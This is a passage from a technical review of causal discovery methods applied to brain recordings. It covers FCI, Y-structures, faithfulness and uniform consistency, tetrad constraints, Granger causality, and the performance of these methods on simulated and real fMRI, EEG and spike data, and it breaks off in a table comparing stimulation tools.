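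The extra tests take a lot of computation. *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (2011) describes FCI as computationally infeasible for large graphs and proposes a faster version, RFCI, which runs fewer tests but may leave more marks undetermined. Discarding trials is a form of selection, which also complicates the search. *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (2013) shows that FCI still works when selection may have occurred, but its marks then have a different meaning and are usually less informative.

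Shen, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Opportunities with Causal Discovery Algorithms*, tested FCI and a score-based method on clinical data about Alzheimer's disease from 1,008 people. The variables included brain metabolism, two proteins linked to the disease, a risk gene and the diagnosis. Both methods came close to a diagram the researchers had built from the literature, and did best with repeated measurements over time and as much prior knowledge as possible. The result is encouraging, but the problem was easier than most in neuroscience because researchers already knew much of the causal order.

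### The Y-structure

One collider is enough to find that X does not cause R, but finding that X does cause R, and that no hidden variable affects both, takes a more complex pattern. *A theoretical study of Y structures for causal discovery* (Mani, Spirtes and Cooper, 2012) shows that a pattern among four variables can be enough.

Suppose the contrast of a picture (S) and the loudness of a tone (T) both affect a neuron's firing rate (X), which affects the response (R). The diagram is S → X ← T with X → R, which looks like a letter Y when drawn with R at the bottom. It implies that S and T are independent but become dependent given X, and that each predicts R but not given X.

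In these results, S and T are independent on their own but dependent given X, so X must be a collider between them and therefore not a cause of either. If a hidden variable H affected both X and R, conditioning on X would open the path S → X ← H → R, and contrast would help to predict the response among trials with the same firing rate. It doesn't, so there is no such H. The same reasoning rules out an arrow from R to X. X and R are still dependent, so the only remaining explanation is that X causes R. Mani and colleagues prove that, given faithfulness, no diagram that fits this pattern has a confounder of X and R, however many hidden variables it contains.

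Only the lower arrow has this guarantee. A hidden variable affecting both S and X, and another affecting both T and X, would produce the same independences even if neither S nor T affected X. In a 2026 review, Ni gives a related warning about chains. Suppose a hidden variable H affects two brain areas, and only the second area affects the response:

X₁ = H + noise; X₂ = bX₁ + H + noise; R = X₂ + noise.

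H and all the noise terms are independent, with variance 1. The first area and the response are independent given the second area, just as they would be in the chain X₁ → X₂ → R without H. But a regression of X₂ on X₁ gives a slope of b + 0.5. If b is 0, the slope is still 0.5, even though the first area affects neither the second area nor the response. Ni writes that a chain-shaped pattern of independences "cannot certify the causal interpretation of its fitted coefficients". If all the variables are normally distributed, a stronger hidden influence can also offset a smaller b, leaving the distribution of the recorded variables unchanged.

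Selection can also make the Y-structure unreliable, for example if an experimenter drops trials on which the animal moved. *Local Constraint-Based Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2022) proves that a related pattern, the extended Y-structure, remains reliable when trials may have been selected and when the diagram contains loops.

### One randomised stimulus

The tone T had only one job in this argument, which was to help show that X does not cause S. If the experimenter picks the contrast at random, this is already known, and T becomes unnecessary. Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues prove the resulting rule. If S is randomised and comes before X and R, then X causes R if three conditions hold:

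1. S and X are dependent;
2. S and R are dependent;
3. S and R are independent given X.

Because the stimulus S is random, the first two conditions mean that it affects both X and R. Independences alone could not establish that S affects X. By faithfulness, the third condition means that every causal path from S to R runs through X, so X affects R. Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues point out that their proof needs only this consequence of faithfulness. As in the Y-structure, the third condition also rules out a hidden common cause of X and R.

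In Model A, S and R are independent, so X is a collider and does not cause R. In Model B, S and R are dependent but become independent given X, so X causes R and nothing confounds them. The two models belong to the family introduced earlier,

R = bX + 3(1 − b)H + noise,

in which b is the effect of the firing rate on the response. Recording a randomised S gives these results:

| b | Correlation of S and R | Correlation of S and R given X | Conclusion about X |
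|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Model A) | 0 | −0.46 | does not cause R |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | −0.23 | none |
| 1 (Model B) | 0.32 | 0 | causes R, unconfounded |
| 1.5 | 0.47 | 0.23 | none |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.46 | none |

The search is conclusive only for members A and B. If X has an effect on R and is also confounded with it, no independence remains. FCI then connects all three variables, and even if we know the order of events, we can't tell whether X causes R, shares a hidden cause with it, or both. This is likely to be the usual outcome, because many neural variables that affect behaviour are probably also confounded with it. An experimenter who assumes that contrast affects the response only through X could still calculate b by using contrast as an instrument, but the independence tests can't confirm that assumption.

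Randomising a stimulus also does little to show whether one brain area drives another when the stimulus reaches them by different routes. In Weichwald and Peters's alcohol example, described earlier, randomising who drinks cannot settle whether one brain region drives another. Many ordinary stimuli present the same problem, since a picture or a sound soon affects activity across much of the brain. Settling the question would require intervening on the regions themselves. Weichwald and Peters cite a result that, when hidden variables are possible, d recorded variables may require as many as d such targeted experiments.

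### The rule applied to EEG

Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues tried their rule on three people who had practised controlling the power of gamma oscillations (55 to 85 Hz) in their own right superior parietal cortex. A ball on a screen rose and fell with this power. S was the instruction on each trial to move the ball up or down, and the two instructions came in pseudo-random order. Each session had 30 one-minute trials of each kind. People needed several sessions to learn the task, so the researchers analysed only the last two of each person's five.

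X was gamma power in the trained area. In place of a behavioural response, the researchers used gamma power at each of 15,028 locations on the surface of the cortex. Earlier work had found that magnetic stimulation of the network containing the parietal area changed activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, so they expected an effect there.

The third condition requires testing conditional independence given a continuous variable, which is difficult. The researchers used an easier test instead: they fitted a straight line to predict gamma power at a location from X, then checked whether the prediction errors were independent of S and X together. They prove that if the errors are independent, then the instruction S and gamma power at that location are independent given X. The reverse isn't true, so the method can miss a nonlinear effect. The researchers required p below 0.01 to accept a dependence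 and p above 0.25 to accept an independence.

The test was positive at 4,674 locations (31.1 per cent), most strongly in the medial prefrontal cortex on both sides, as they had predicted. When they reversed the test to check whether each location affected the trained area, only nine locations were positive. Changing the threshold from 0.25 to other values between 0.1 and 0.8 did not qualitatively change the results.

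The contrast between the two directions is the best evidence in the study. But EEG estimates of activity at one location can contain signal from another. If the estimate for a prefrontal location were a mixture of the parietal signal and unrelated noise, it would pass the test in one direction and fail it in the other, as these locations did. Leakage is a less likely explanation for the medial prefrontal cortex, which is some distance from the trained area, but it could explain some of the other positive locations. Each session also had only 60 trials, so the third test could easily have missed a real dependence.

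The researchers also estimated error rates with simulated brain signals. With at least 30 trials per condition, they expected their method to find up to 90 per cent of real effects and to produce a false effect less than 1.5 per cent of the time. The simulations covered the five possible diagrams in which S affects both neural variables. None of these had a hidden common cause, so the low error rate doesn't apply to the problem the rule was meant to solve.

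Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues recommend the method for choosing which causal relations to test by intervention, because they hold that only interventions can prove causation. They also suggest using it with a behavioural response as the final variable, which would test directly whether neural activity drives behaviour. They think a single number may not capture the relevant activity, in which case researchers would have to search for a weighted combination of signals that meets the three conditions. *MERLiN* (2015) develops such a search for EEG, looking for a combination of the mixed signals that is affected by a given brain region but is not a direct effect of the stimulus.

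### A model that defeats the rule

The third model from the start, here called Model C, passes all three tests although X has no effect on R. As before, X = S + H + N, but now

R = S + 2H + noise of variance 5.

Contrast (S) affects the response (R) without going through the neuron, yet S and R are independent given the firing rate (X) because two influences cancel. Among trials with the same firing rate, when contrast is one unit higher, H + N is one unit lower. H and N have equal variances, so alertness (H) is on average half a unit lower. This reduces R by 2 × 0.5 = 1, which exactly offsets the direct effect of contrast.

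Model C matches Model B on S, X and R, so the rule leads to the same conclusion for both, that X causes R without confounding. A regression also gives X an effect of 1 in both. These results are correct for Model B but wrong for Model C.

Model C violates faithfulness. The usual defence of assuming faithfulness is that an exact cancellation like this has probability zero. If alertness affected the response with a strength of 1.9 instead of 2, S and R would be dependent given X, but a test would have great difficulty detecting it. In the next table, the strength varies and the noise is adjusted to keep the variance of R at 10. The last column gives the number of trials needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the dependence at the 5 per cent level.

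| Effect of H on R | Slope of R on X | True effect of X on R | Correlation of S and R given X | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Model C) | 1 | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |
| 1.9 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.015 | about 34,000 |
| 1.5 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.073 | about 1,500 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.14 | about 410 |

With 300 trials, a test would miss the dependence more often than not for any strength between about 1.2 and 2.65. The variance of R limits the strength to values from −3 to 3. If all of these were equally likely, nearly a quarter would fall in the range where the test usually misses the dependence. So a false conclusion that has probability zero with unlimited data is quite likely with a typical number of trials.

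### Why there is no guaranteed error rate

Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, proved that this problem is general. Search algorithms that allow for hidden variables are pointwise consistent, meaning that for any particular faithful model, the chance of a wrong answer approaches zero as the number of trials grows. But the number of trials required depends on the model, which the investigator doesn't know. With a uniformly consistent method, a single number of trials would be enough to keep errors rare for every model. The paper shows that no such method exists when there may be unmeasured confounders, even if faithfulness holds.

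For any number of trials, two models with different causal effects can produce data too similar to realistically tell them apart. In Model C, for example, one can choose a strength so close to 2 that, for that number of trials, the data look as if they came from Model B, even though Model C is faithful. The theorem also rules out valid confidence intervals that shrink towards the true effect as trials accumulate. It applies to Bayesian and score-based methods as well as independence tests, so changing the algorithm does not help.

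Scheines and Spirtes, who co-wrote the paper, helped to create these search methods, so the result comes from people who know the methods well. In defence of faithfulness, the paper notes that researchers who drop variables with small regression coefficients implicitly make a similar assumption, because they treat a conditional independence as the absence of an effect. But faithfulness excludes most of the possible patterns of independence. According to the paper, four variables can have 18,300 different sets of conditional independences, and causal diagrams without hidden variables can faithfully represent fewer than 1,000 of them.

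One response is to make a stronger assumption, called strong faithfulness, which requires every dependence that the diagram implies to exceed some fixed size, such as a partial correlation of 0.1. This makes uniform guarantees possible, because enough trials will reveal any dependence of that size. But *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) acknowledges that the assumption can no longer be justified by arguing that violations have probability zero. Strong faithfulness excludes near-cancellations as well as exact ones, so the excluded region has nonzero volume.

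Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, studied how large that region is. Each possible cancellation is a surface in the space of causal strengths, and a model violates strong faithfulness if it lies close to any of these surfaces. Larger diagrams have many surfaces, some strongly curved, so the region around them can fill much of the space. PC needs only part of the assumption, because it never conditions on sets larger than the greatest number of neighbours of any variable. Even so, Uhler and colleagues find the assumption restrictive for trees, diagrams with just one path between any two variables, and consider PC problematic for trees with many variables. The diagram for a recording of hundreds of neurons would usually be far more tangled than a tree.

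Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, proposed a less demanding assumption that limits near-cancellations only among three variables that are all directly connected to one another. This assumption must also hold in the system under study, and the recordings alone cannot establish that it does.

This suggests that researchers running a neural experiment should report how large a dependence their data could have missed. With 300 trials and an estimated partial correlation of zero, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.11. That interval is consistent with Model B, but also with many versions of Model C in which X has no effect.

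### Inferring the hidden variables

Some methods try to recover information about the hidden variables themselves. They use features of the data other than conditional independence, and each depends on further assumptions.

The oldest idea uses products of covariances. Suppose a hidden input H with variance 1 drives four neurons with strengths 1, 2, 3 and 0.5, and each neuron also has independent noise. No set of the recorded neurons makes any two of them independent, so PC and FCI would leave all four connected. But the covariance of any two neurons is the product of their strengths. Writing c₁₂ for the covariance of neurons 1 and 2, we get

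c₁₂c₃₄ = 2 × 1.5 = 3 and c₁₃c₂₄ = 3 × 1 = 3.

This equality is called a tetrad constraint, and it holds for any strengths as long as H is the only link among the four neurons. Suppose neuron 1 also excites neuron 2 directly with strength 0.5, and neuron 1's noise has variance 1. The two products become 4.5 and 3.75, so the constraint fails. A third product, c₁₄c₂₃, still equals c₁₃c₂₄ at 3.75, which suggests that the extra link connects either neurons 1 and 2 or neurons 3 and 4.

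Silva, Scheines and colleagues (2006), in *Learning the Structure of Linear Latent Variable Models*, used constraints on associations to search for separate groups of recorded variables in which a single unrecorded cause explains all the dependence among the members. Their procedure then looks for causal relations among those hidden causes. This could suit brain imaging, where each sensor or voxel measures the activity of interest only indirectly. The procedure assumes faithfulness, linear relations and a diagram without loops, and its guarantee is only pointwise. It also assumes that no recorded variable affects a hidden one. That may be reasonable for scalp electrodes, which only measure, but is hard to defend for recorded neurons, because they send signals to thousands of unrecorded ones. Silva and colleagues illustrated the method with social science data.

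A tetrad constraint is more informative than ordinary factor analysis, which summarises recorded activity as a few latent factors. Ni explains that the same covariances usually fit many different sets of factors, because one can rotate the factors into new combinations. Rotation, unlike renaming or rescaling, can change which neurons a factor appears to influence. A factor computed from a population of neurons therefore need not correspond to any single hidden cause.

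Non-normal noise can also help, as in LiNGAM. But when some variables are hidden, the recorded signals mix more independent sources than there are signals, and LiNGAM's basic argument is no longer enough to identify the effects. Ni describes extensions that can still recover some causal relations and indicate which pairs are confounded. Other results assume that relationships are curved and limit how steeply they can grow.

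A newer approach compares several conditions. Suppose that on some days the neuron's private noise N has a variance of 4 instead of 1, and nothing else in the family of models above changes. The variance of X rises by 3, and the covariance of X and R rises by 3b. Dividing the second change by the first gives b, even though H remains hidden and all the variables are normally distributed. In Model A the covariance stays the same, and in Model B it doubles from 3 to 6.

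*Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding* (Xu, Hyvärinen and Magliacane, 2026) develops a general method from variation of this kind. The method first recovers the part of each variable that the other recorded variables don't explain, then uses the absence of loops to work out the direct effects. Finally, it tests whether the unexplained parts are dependent, which would indicate a hidden common cause. It can identify a single diagram even when X affects R and is also confounded with it, whereas FCI usually leaves several diagrams possible. It doesn't require faithfulness or non-normal noise.

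The method also requires strong assumptions. All relations must be linear, and the recorded variables must not affect the hidden ones. The unexplained parts must also vary across conditions in a way that makes them recoverable. In one version, each part as a whole, including any hidden influence, is scaled by its own factor from one condition to the next. The method can detect every hidden common cause only if their influences don't cancel. For example, suppose two hidden variables have equal variance, and one recorded variable receives their sum while another receives their difference. The two unexplained parts are then uncorrelated. If all the variables are normally distributed, these parts are also independent, so the method would miss the confounding.

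Xu and colleagues report accurate results on simulated and partly simulated data. In neuroscience, the conditions could be different sessions, tasks or drug doses. The hardest assumption to meet would probably be that the direct effects among recorded variables stay the same across these conditions. Attention and arousal can change a neuron's gain (how strongly it responds to a given input) as well as its noise, and a change in gain is a change in the direct effect.

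## How causal search performs on brain recordings

Brain recordings usually contain delayed, blurred or mixed versions of the variables in a causal diagram, which disrupts the independences that causal search relies on. Measuring how much this reduces accuracy requires the true diagram. Researchers rarely know it for a living brain, so most accuracy tests use simulated recordings. The usual scores are precision, the share of reported arrows that are real, and recall, the share of real arrows that the method reports. F1 combines the two into one number, which is 1 only if both are 1.

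### Granger causality

Most recordings are time series, so the order of events can help to direct the arrows. The economist Clive Granger proposed a way to use it in 1969. Let R be a response that changes continuously, such as an animal's running speed. X Granger-causes R if the past of X improves a prediction of R from the rest of the recorded past. The usual test fits the regression

R(t) = Σ aₖR(t − k) + Σ bₖX(t − k) + the past of the other recorded signals + noise

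and checks whether every bₖ is zero.

Granger's test checks whether the present value of R is independent of the past of X, given the rest of the recorded past. If no common cause is hidden, every effect takes at least one time step, and the causal Markov condition and faithfulness hold, then all the direct causes of R lie in the recorded past, and the test finds a dependence exactly when an arrow runs from X to R. With unlimited data, a constraint-based search such as PC, using the same time order, would find the same arrows. Granger's test conditions on the whole recorded past at once, while PC looks for a small conditioning set that makes two variables independent. Biswas, Sripada and colleagues (2025) add in *CITS* that the classical Granger test assumes linear effects and normal noise, whereas a constraint-based search can use any independence test. A pairwise version of Granger's test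 ignores the other recorded signals, which makes them hidden variables.

Hidden variables undo the method even when the timing is perfect. Let moment-to-moment changes in alertness (H) reach a sensory neuron (X) after one time step and the muscles (R) after two:

X(t) = H(t − 1) + noise; R(t) = H(t − 2) + noise.

H takes a new, independent value at every step, and H and the noise terms all have variance 1. The latest value of X then predicts the next value of R with a slope of 0.5 and accounts for a quarter of R's variance, although setting X would not change R. If all the variables are normally distributed, X and R have exactly the same joint distribution as in a system where X drives R with an effect of 0.5. Like Models A and B, the two systems cannot be distinguished using X and R alone, even if we know which signal came first.

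### Simulated brain scans

In 2011 Smith and colleagues published a test of 38 search procedures on fMRI data simulated from networks of brain regions under 28 conditions. According to FMRIB Analysis Group's *NetSim*, several procedures, including partial correlation, were good at detecting which regions were connected. The directions of the connections were much harder to recover. Methods that rely on time lags, such as Granger causality, performed very poorly. Patel's tau, which compares how often each region is active when the other is, could recover them reasonably well. But *A Functional Data Method for Causal Dynamic Network Modeling of Task-Related fMRI* gives Patel's tau a score of 0.55 on the simulation with 50 regions, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recovery scores 1. The paper's own model of network dynamics scored 0.95.

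Drawing the region boundaries wrongly was extremely damaging, because a recorded region that mixes the activity of two real ones spoils conditional independences, as other blurred measurements do.

Ramsey, Hanson and Glymour (2011) responded in *Multi-subject search correctly identifies causal connections and most causal directions* by pooling data from several people. A pooled search can score each diagram separately on each person's data and then average the scores, so it keeps an arrow only if the arrow helps to explain the data from the group as a whole. They reported that pooling recovered the connections and most of their directions in the same simulations. The result describes the group and assumes that its members have largely the same diagram. Ramsey, Halchenko and colleagues had already addressed some other complications, such as regions that are missing in some people, in *Six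 problems for causal inference from fMRI*.

A method that works in simulations may not work on brain recordings. *Increasing robustness of pairwise methods for effective connectivity in magnetic resonance imaging* describes a rare test on scans of rats with epilepsy, where electrodes inside the brain had also shown how activity spread among three of the scanned regions. Patel's tau did no better than chance at finding the directions. Granger causality got them right at the group level after correction for the blood-flow response, as did dynamic causal modelling, which fits an explicit model of neural activity and blood flow. This reverses the ranking from the simulations, although three regions in epileptic rats are a narrow basis for choosing a method.

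### Blood-flow delays and slow sampling

An fMRI signal follows neural activity by several seconds, and the delay differs between regions. Sanchez-Romero, Ramsey and colleagues used Smith's simulator in *Estimating feedforward and feedback effective connections from fMRI time series* (2019). In the simulator, activity takes about 50 milliseconds to affect the next region, while the blood-flow delay varies across regions with a standard deviation of half a second. If these delays are independent and normally distributed, the effect's signal comes before the cause's in about 47 per cent of connected pairs, so using the order of the signals to identify the cause is hardly better than chance.

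A method can avoid some of this by using relations between signals at the same moment. *Directed functional connectivity using dynamic graphical models* uses such a method. In its simulations, the method detected the true direction 72 to 77 per cent of the time when the delays of connected regions differed by 0.4 to 0.8 seconds. With larger differences, it missed more directions but did not report more reversed ones.

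Slow sampling would be a problem even if all the delays were equal. If a neural signal keeps half its value from one 50-millisecond step to the next, less than a ten-millionth of it remains after 1.2 seconds, which is a fairly short interval between fMRI images. A cause and its effect then appear in the same image, and a regression on earlier images can detect little apart from slower changes in activity.

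Sanchez-Romero and colleagues measured how slow sampling affects Granger causality. It recovered the arrows perfectly from noiseless neural activity sampled every 5 milliseconds. With simulated blood-flow signals, taking an image every 3 seconds instead of every 1.2 seconds cut its recall by more than 40 per cent. The slower rate made no significant difference to FASK and Two-Step, two methods they introduced, which ignore time order and treat each image as a separate observation. These methods infer the direction of each arrow from the shape of the signals' distributions, much as LiNGAM does, so they need signals that are not normally distributed. The researchers found significant skewness in the real scans they examined, but acknowledged that how far fMRI signals depart from normality is still controversial.

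### Sensors that mix sources

In EEG, the mixing of sources alone can produce a sizeable correlation between electrodes. If two independent sources each have variance 1, and each of two electrodes records a different source at full strength and the other at 0.3 strength, the electrode signals correlate at 0.55, even though neither source affects the other and they share no cause. A causal search on the electrode signals would try to explain this correlation causally, so researchers usually estimate the sources first and search among the estimates.

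Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Causal Discovery from Indirect Neuroimaging Observations*, trained a neural network called INCAMA to do both steps together, for EEG and for fMRI. It learned from simulated brains with known connections. These are its F1 scores on simulated recordings:

| Method | EEG | fMRI |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the activity, then apply Granger causality (best version) | 0.18 | 0.25 |
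| INCAMA without the step that undoes the measurement | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| INCAMA without using changes over time | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Full INCAMA | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The accompanying proof assumes that the original activity can be recovered from the measurements, that the modelled regions have no hidden common cause, and that every effect takes some time. It also assumes that the connections change during the recording, independently of one another, because such changes help to reveal direction. Using these changes accounts for most of the gain in EEG but adds nothing in fMRI, where one image every two seconds is too slow to show them. The comparison with Granger causality is a little unfair, since INCAMA was trained on simulations like those in the test.

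Bae and colleagues then applied INCAMA to scans of 1,079 people performing a motor task. The true diagram was unknown, so they checked the output against 12 well-established connections between visual and motor areas, out of 4,556 possible arrows. INCAMA found 61 per cent of the 12, against 14 per cent for random guessing. Only 1.1 per cent of the arrows it reported were among the 12, but it reported so many that the highest possible figure was 1.8 per cent. The result suggests that INCAMA detects some real connections, but it is little evidence about whether the other arrows are correct. The model also leaves out the thalamus and other deep structures, which can drive several cortical regions at once. Bae and colleagues do not treat this test as causal validation.

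Researchers can learn more from EEG if they make stronger assumptions. In *Identifying Neural Source Dynamics from Unknown Local Interventions*, Mussabayeva, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose briefly changing how one source responds to the others. This can activate sources that would otherwise stay silent, which is necessary for finding out what they affect. The experimenter does not need to know which source changed or by how much, but does need to know how the signal from every source reaches the electrodes and what activity each trial starts with. The interactions must also be linear. In simulated EEG with twelve sources and nine electrodes, ordinary trials activated only four sources. With eight such changes, the method recovered all the interactions in all 32 systems, while methods without useful changes succeeded in none. Accuracy falls if a change affects more than one source or if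 the model of the head is wrong.

### Feedback loops

Giving each region a separate variable for each moment removes feedback loops from a diagram, but only if the recordings are fast enough. In slow recordings, activity may go round a loop many times between two images.

A loop can then hide itself. Suppose X excites R and R inhibits X:

R = 0.5X + noise; X = −0.5R + noise.

If the two noise terms are independent and have equal variance, X and R are uncorrelated. PC would remove the line between them at once, even though setting X one unit higher raises R by 0.5. This is another failure of faithfulness, this time with only two variables.

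Only two of Smith's 28 conditions contained loops. Sanchez-Romero and colleagues simulated 18 small networks with various kinds of loops. They subtracted each region's average from each simulated scan, then joined the scans in groups of ten, which gave each method 5,000 images. Without the subtraction, two unrelated regions would appear correlated if both had higher averages in the same scans. FASK and Two-Step had the best combination of precision and recall. Granger causality found most of the true arrows, but often produced a two-way connection where influence ran only one way.

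The researchers then tested their two methods on larger networks modelled on the wiring of the macaque cortex, which anatomists had mapped by injecting tracers. The table gives the scores for directed connections.

| Simulated network | Regions | Connections | FASK precision | FASK recall | Two-Step precision | Two-Step recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinned-out | 28 | 52 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
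| Long-range connections only | 67 | 161 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| The same, with some inhibition | 67 | 161 | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Complete | 91 | 1,615 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.28 |

As the example with X and R would suggest, inhibition made two-way connections harder to detect. In the third network, nine of the 19 two-way connections were excitatory in one direction and inhibitory in the other. FASK detected 44 per cent of the two-way connections, down from 81 per cent, and Two-Step detected 50 per cent, down from 93 per cent. In the complete network, both methods missed most of the connections. They might do better on a real brain, because the researchers had to make the simulated connections very weak to keep the activity stable.

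The researchers also tried both methods on real scans of nine people judging whether pairs of words rhymed. The analysis included eight brain regions and one variable for the timing of the stimuli. Brain activity could not have affected that timing, and both methods correctly drew arrows out of the timing variable and none into it. This is a sound check, but a method could pass it and still get the arrows between regions wrong. When the researchers pooled resting scans from 23 people, neither method reliably found the main pathway into the hippocampus, even though anatomists know this pathway exists.

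None of these simulations tested what happens when a common cause is hidden, though Two-Step allows for hidden causes in theory. *Bayesian Causal Discovery with Cycles and Latent Confounders* (Jin, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that observations alone can identify a single diagram among the recorded variables, even when it has both loops and hidden common causes. The proof assumes linear effects, normally distributed hidden causes, and non-normal noise in each recorded variable. The method uses this difference in distribution to separate the hidden causes from the noise.

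The method also requires that no two loops share a variable. This rules out the macaque network, which has 214 two-way connections among 91 regions. At most 45 such connections could exist without any two sharing a region. Jin and colleagues applied the method to data from a study of women with or at risk of HIV, but it has had no comparable test on brain recordings.

### Neurons that are nearly duplicates

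Neighbouring neurons or voxels can carry almost the same signal. Suppose neuron X₁ has variance 1 and drives the response, R = X₁ + noise of variance 1. A second neuron, X₂, equals X₁ plus noise of variance 0.04 and has no effect on R. Both neurons correlate with the response at about 0.7, but the correlation between X₁ and R given X₂ is only 0.19, and a test with 100 trials would miss it about half the time. When the test misses it, the order-independent version of PC would remove the line between X₁ and R. It would also remove the line between X₂ and R, because X₂ is independent of R given X₁, so neither neuron would appear to be related to the behaviour.

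A small measurement error can even make X₁ and X₂ appear to swap roles. If the recording of X₁ has an error of variance 0.1, a regression of R on both recordings gives X₁ a coefficient of 0.28 and X₂ a coefficient of 0.69. Collecting more trials makes these wrong estimates look more certain without correcting them.

*Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks* (Das and Fiete, 2020) shows that strong correlations between unconnected neurons tend to make sophisticated methods infer connections between them, even with unlimited data from every cell in a circuit. These errors arise when the statistical model used for the inference does not match the network's true dynamics.

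A search that uses a linear test can find a false link when the true relationships are curved. Suppose a recorded neuron Z, normally distributed with variance 1, drives two other neurons, each equal to Z + 0.5Z² plus its own independent noise of variance 0.5. Adjusting for Z with a straight line removes the Z term but not the Z² term, so the two neurons still have a partial correlation of 0.5. The search would connect them, and more data would not correct the mistake.

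Since no model of real neurons is exactly right, Das and Fiete advise special caution with strongly connected networks. They suggest that researchers might reduce the bias through experiments as well as better analysis, by suppressing activity with a simple external input, which pushes the circuit far from its usual state.

### Spikes and calcium signals

Electrodes that record spikes avoid blood-flow delays and can sample faster than neurons interact. Analysts can lose that advantage by grouping spikes into wide time bins. *Inferring effective networks of spiking neurons using a continuous-time estimator* reports that, in simulated networks of 30 excitatory and 20 inhibitory neurons, a regression method lost substantial precision when the bins grew from 20 to 40 milliseconds.

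CITS, the method of Biswas and colleagues, adapts constraint-based search to such recordings. It cuts one long recording into short windows and treats each window as an observation. Much as PC does, it then looks for a set of values in the window that, when conditioned on, makes an earlier value of one neuron independent of a later value of another. If it finds such a set, it removes the arrow between the two values. It points the remaining arrows forward in time.

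The tests of CITS used five simulated systems of four neurons, with every neuron recorded, and 1,000 time points and 25 repetitions for each system. In a linear network with a common cause and a common effect, CITS scored 99 per cent on a measure that combines hits and false alarms. Granger causality scored 39 per cent, because its regression had to separate highly correlated inputs. In a simulated recurrent network, CITS scored 78 per cent and an earlier version of PC for time series scored 81 per cent.

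Biswas and colleagues also describe conditions under which CITS finds the right arrows despite hidden variables. Activity must depend only on the previous time step, no effect may occur within a step, and the independences among the recorded neurons must match the diagram that connects them. In the alertness example, the recorded signals X and R meet the first two conditions, but CITS would still draw a false arrow from X to R. Only the third condition excludes the example, because it assumes that hidden variables create no dependence across time steps. This is a strong assumption, since alertness, thirst and attention all last much longer than one time step of a spike recording.

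On recordings from the visual cortex, thalamus and hippocampus of mice, CITS found 79 stable connections while the animals viewed natural scenes, 52 for striped patterns and 5 for small patches. The true connections were unknown, so the researchers point to agreement with known anatomy, and to pairs of neurons whose correlation nearly vanishes once a shared cause in the diagram is accounted for (in one pair, it dropped from 0.44 to below 0.1). But CITS leaves a pair unconnected because it found such an independence, so this second check mostly confirms that the algorithm worked as designed.

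These diagrams did not include the stimulus as a variable, although a stimulus can drive many neurons at once and so create false connections between them. The researchers excluded full-screen flashes for that reason. Natural scenes may also have created some false connections, which would help explain why they produced the most connections.

### Behaviour as a variable

Most of these studies leave out behaviour. The rhyming study had a variable for the stimuli but none for people's answers, and the motor-task analysis had none for movement. Even a perfect diagram without behaviour in it would show only which regions influence one another, and any of those regions could be irrelevant to the response.

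Khosravi, Francis and colleagues (2026), in *Granger sensori-behavioral functional taxonomy of neuronal ensemble activity from two-photon calcium imaging*, are an exception. They work with calcium imaging, in which a neuron's fluorescence gives a noisy and blurred picture of its spikes, and they add the stimulus (S) and the behaviour (R) to the network of neurons. They call X an intersection neuron if it passes three tests:

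- S helps to predict X;
- X helps to predict R;
- once X is known, R adds nothing to a prediction of S.

The researchers present these as predictive relations in Granger's sense. But the tests closely resemble Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues' rule for a randomised stimulus. If all three results were exact and faithfulness held, X would therefore be an unconfounded cause of R.

That would mean the stimulus affects the choice only through that one neuron. In a real brain, the stimulus almost certainly affects the choice through many cells, so with enough trials nearly every neuron should fail the third test. A neuron that passes probably does so because there are too few trials to detect the choice's remaining dependence on the stimulus.

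In simulations of 10 neurons over 50 trials, the method identified stimulus, behaviour and intersection neurons almost without error. Behaviour in these simulations depended only on the recorded neurons, so a factor such as alertness could affect it only through them. With only 10 neurons recorded from a network of 50, the method was worse at finding links between neurons but still recovered most stimulus and intersection neurons.

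They also analysed ten experiments in which mice licked after low tones and held back after high ones. The activity of intersection neurons in the auditory cortex differed between correct and incorrect trials, but only when the mouse licked. The difference lasted well after the tone. Again, there was no ground truth, and the analysis covered only ten neurons per experiment, out of 1,798 in total.

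A search that includes behaviour also needs many trials, and a longer recording helps only if it adds trials. Each of these experiments supplied 6,750 images for finding links between neurons, but only 50 choices for finding links to behaviour. With 50 trials, a test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an ordinary correlation only if the correlation is at least about 0.39, and few single neurons predict choices that well.

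Experimenters usually choose the stimulus and record the response, so they could include both in a causal search with little extra work. The known order of events would determine the direction of some arrows before the search begins.

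## Stimulation, silencing and natural randomness as tests

An experimenter who can set a neural variable does not have to infer its effect from patterns of independence. Electric currents, light, drugs and magnetic pulses all change neural activity. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward set out what a manipulation must do before a change in R counts as an effect of X. A manipulation I is an intervention on X with respect to R if:

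1. I causes X;
2. I takes full control of X, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes;
3. every causal path from I to R runs through X;
4. I is independent of anything else that causes R by a route avoiding X.

The last requirement concerns the timing of the manipulation. Someone who stimulates only late in a session, when the animal is tired, cannot separate the effects of stimulation from those of fatigue. Choosing the trials at random prevents this, but it does not stop a current from reaching R by some route other than X.

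### How real tools compare

| Tool | What it does | Control over X | Ways it can bypass X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microstimulation | A current from a fine electrode makes nearby cells fire | Adds spikes to the cells' ordinary activity | The current excites passing fibres and can send spikes backwards to other areas |
| Optogenetics | Light excites or silences cells that carry a light-sensitive protein | Can silence cells almost completely, but often only makes extra spikes more likely | The same light reaches many cells |
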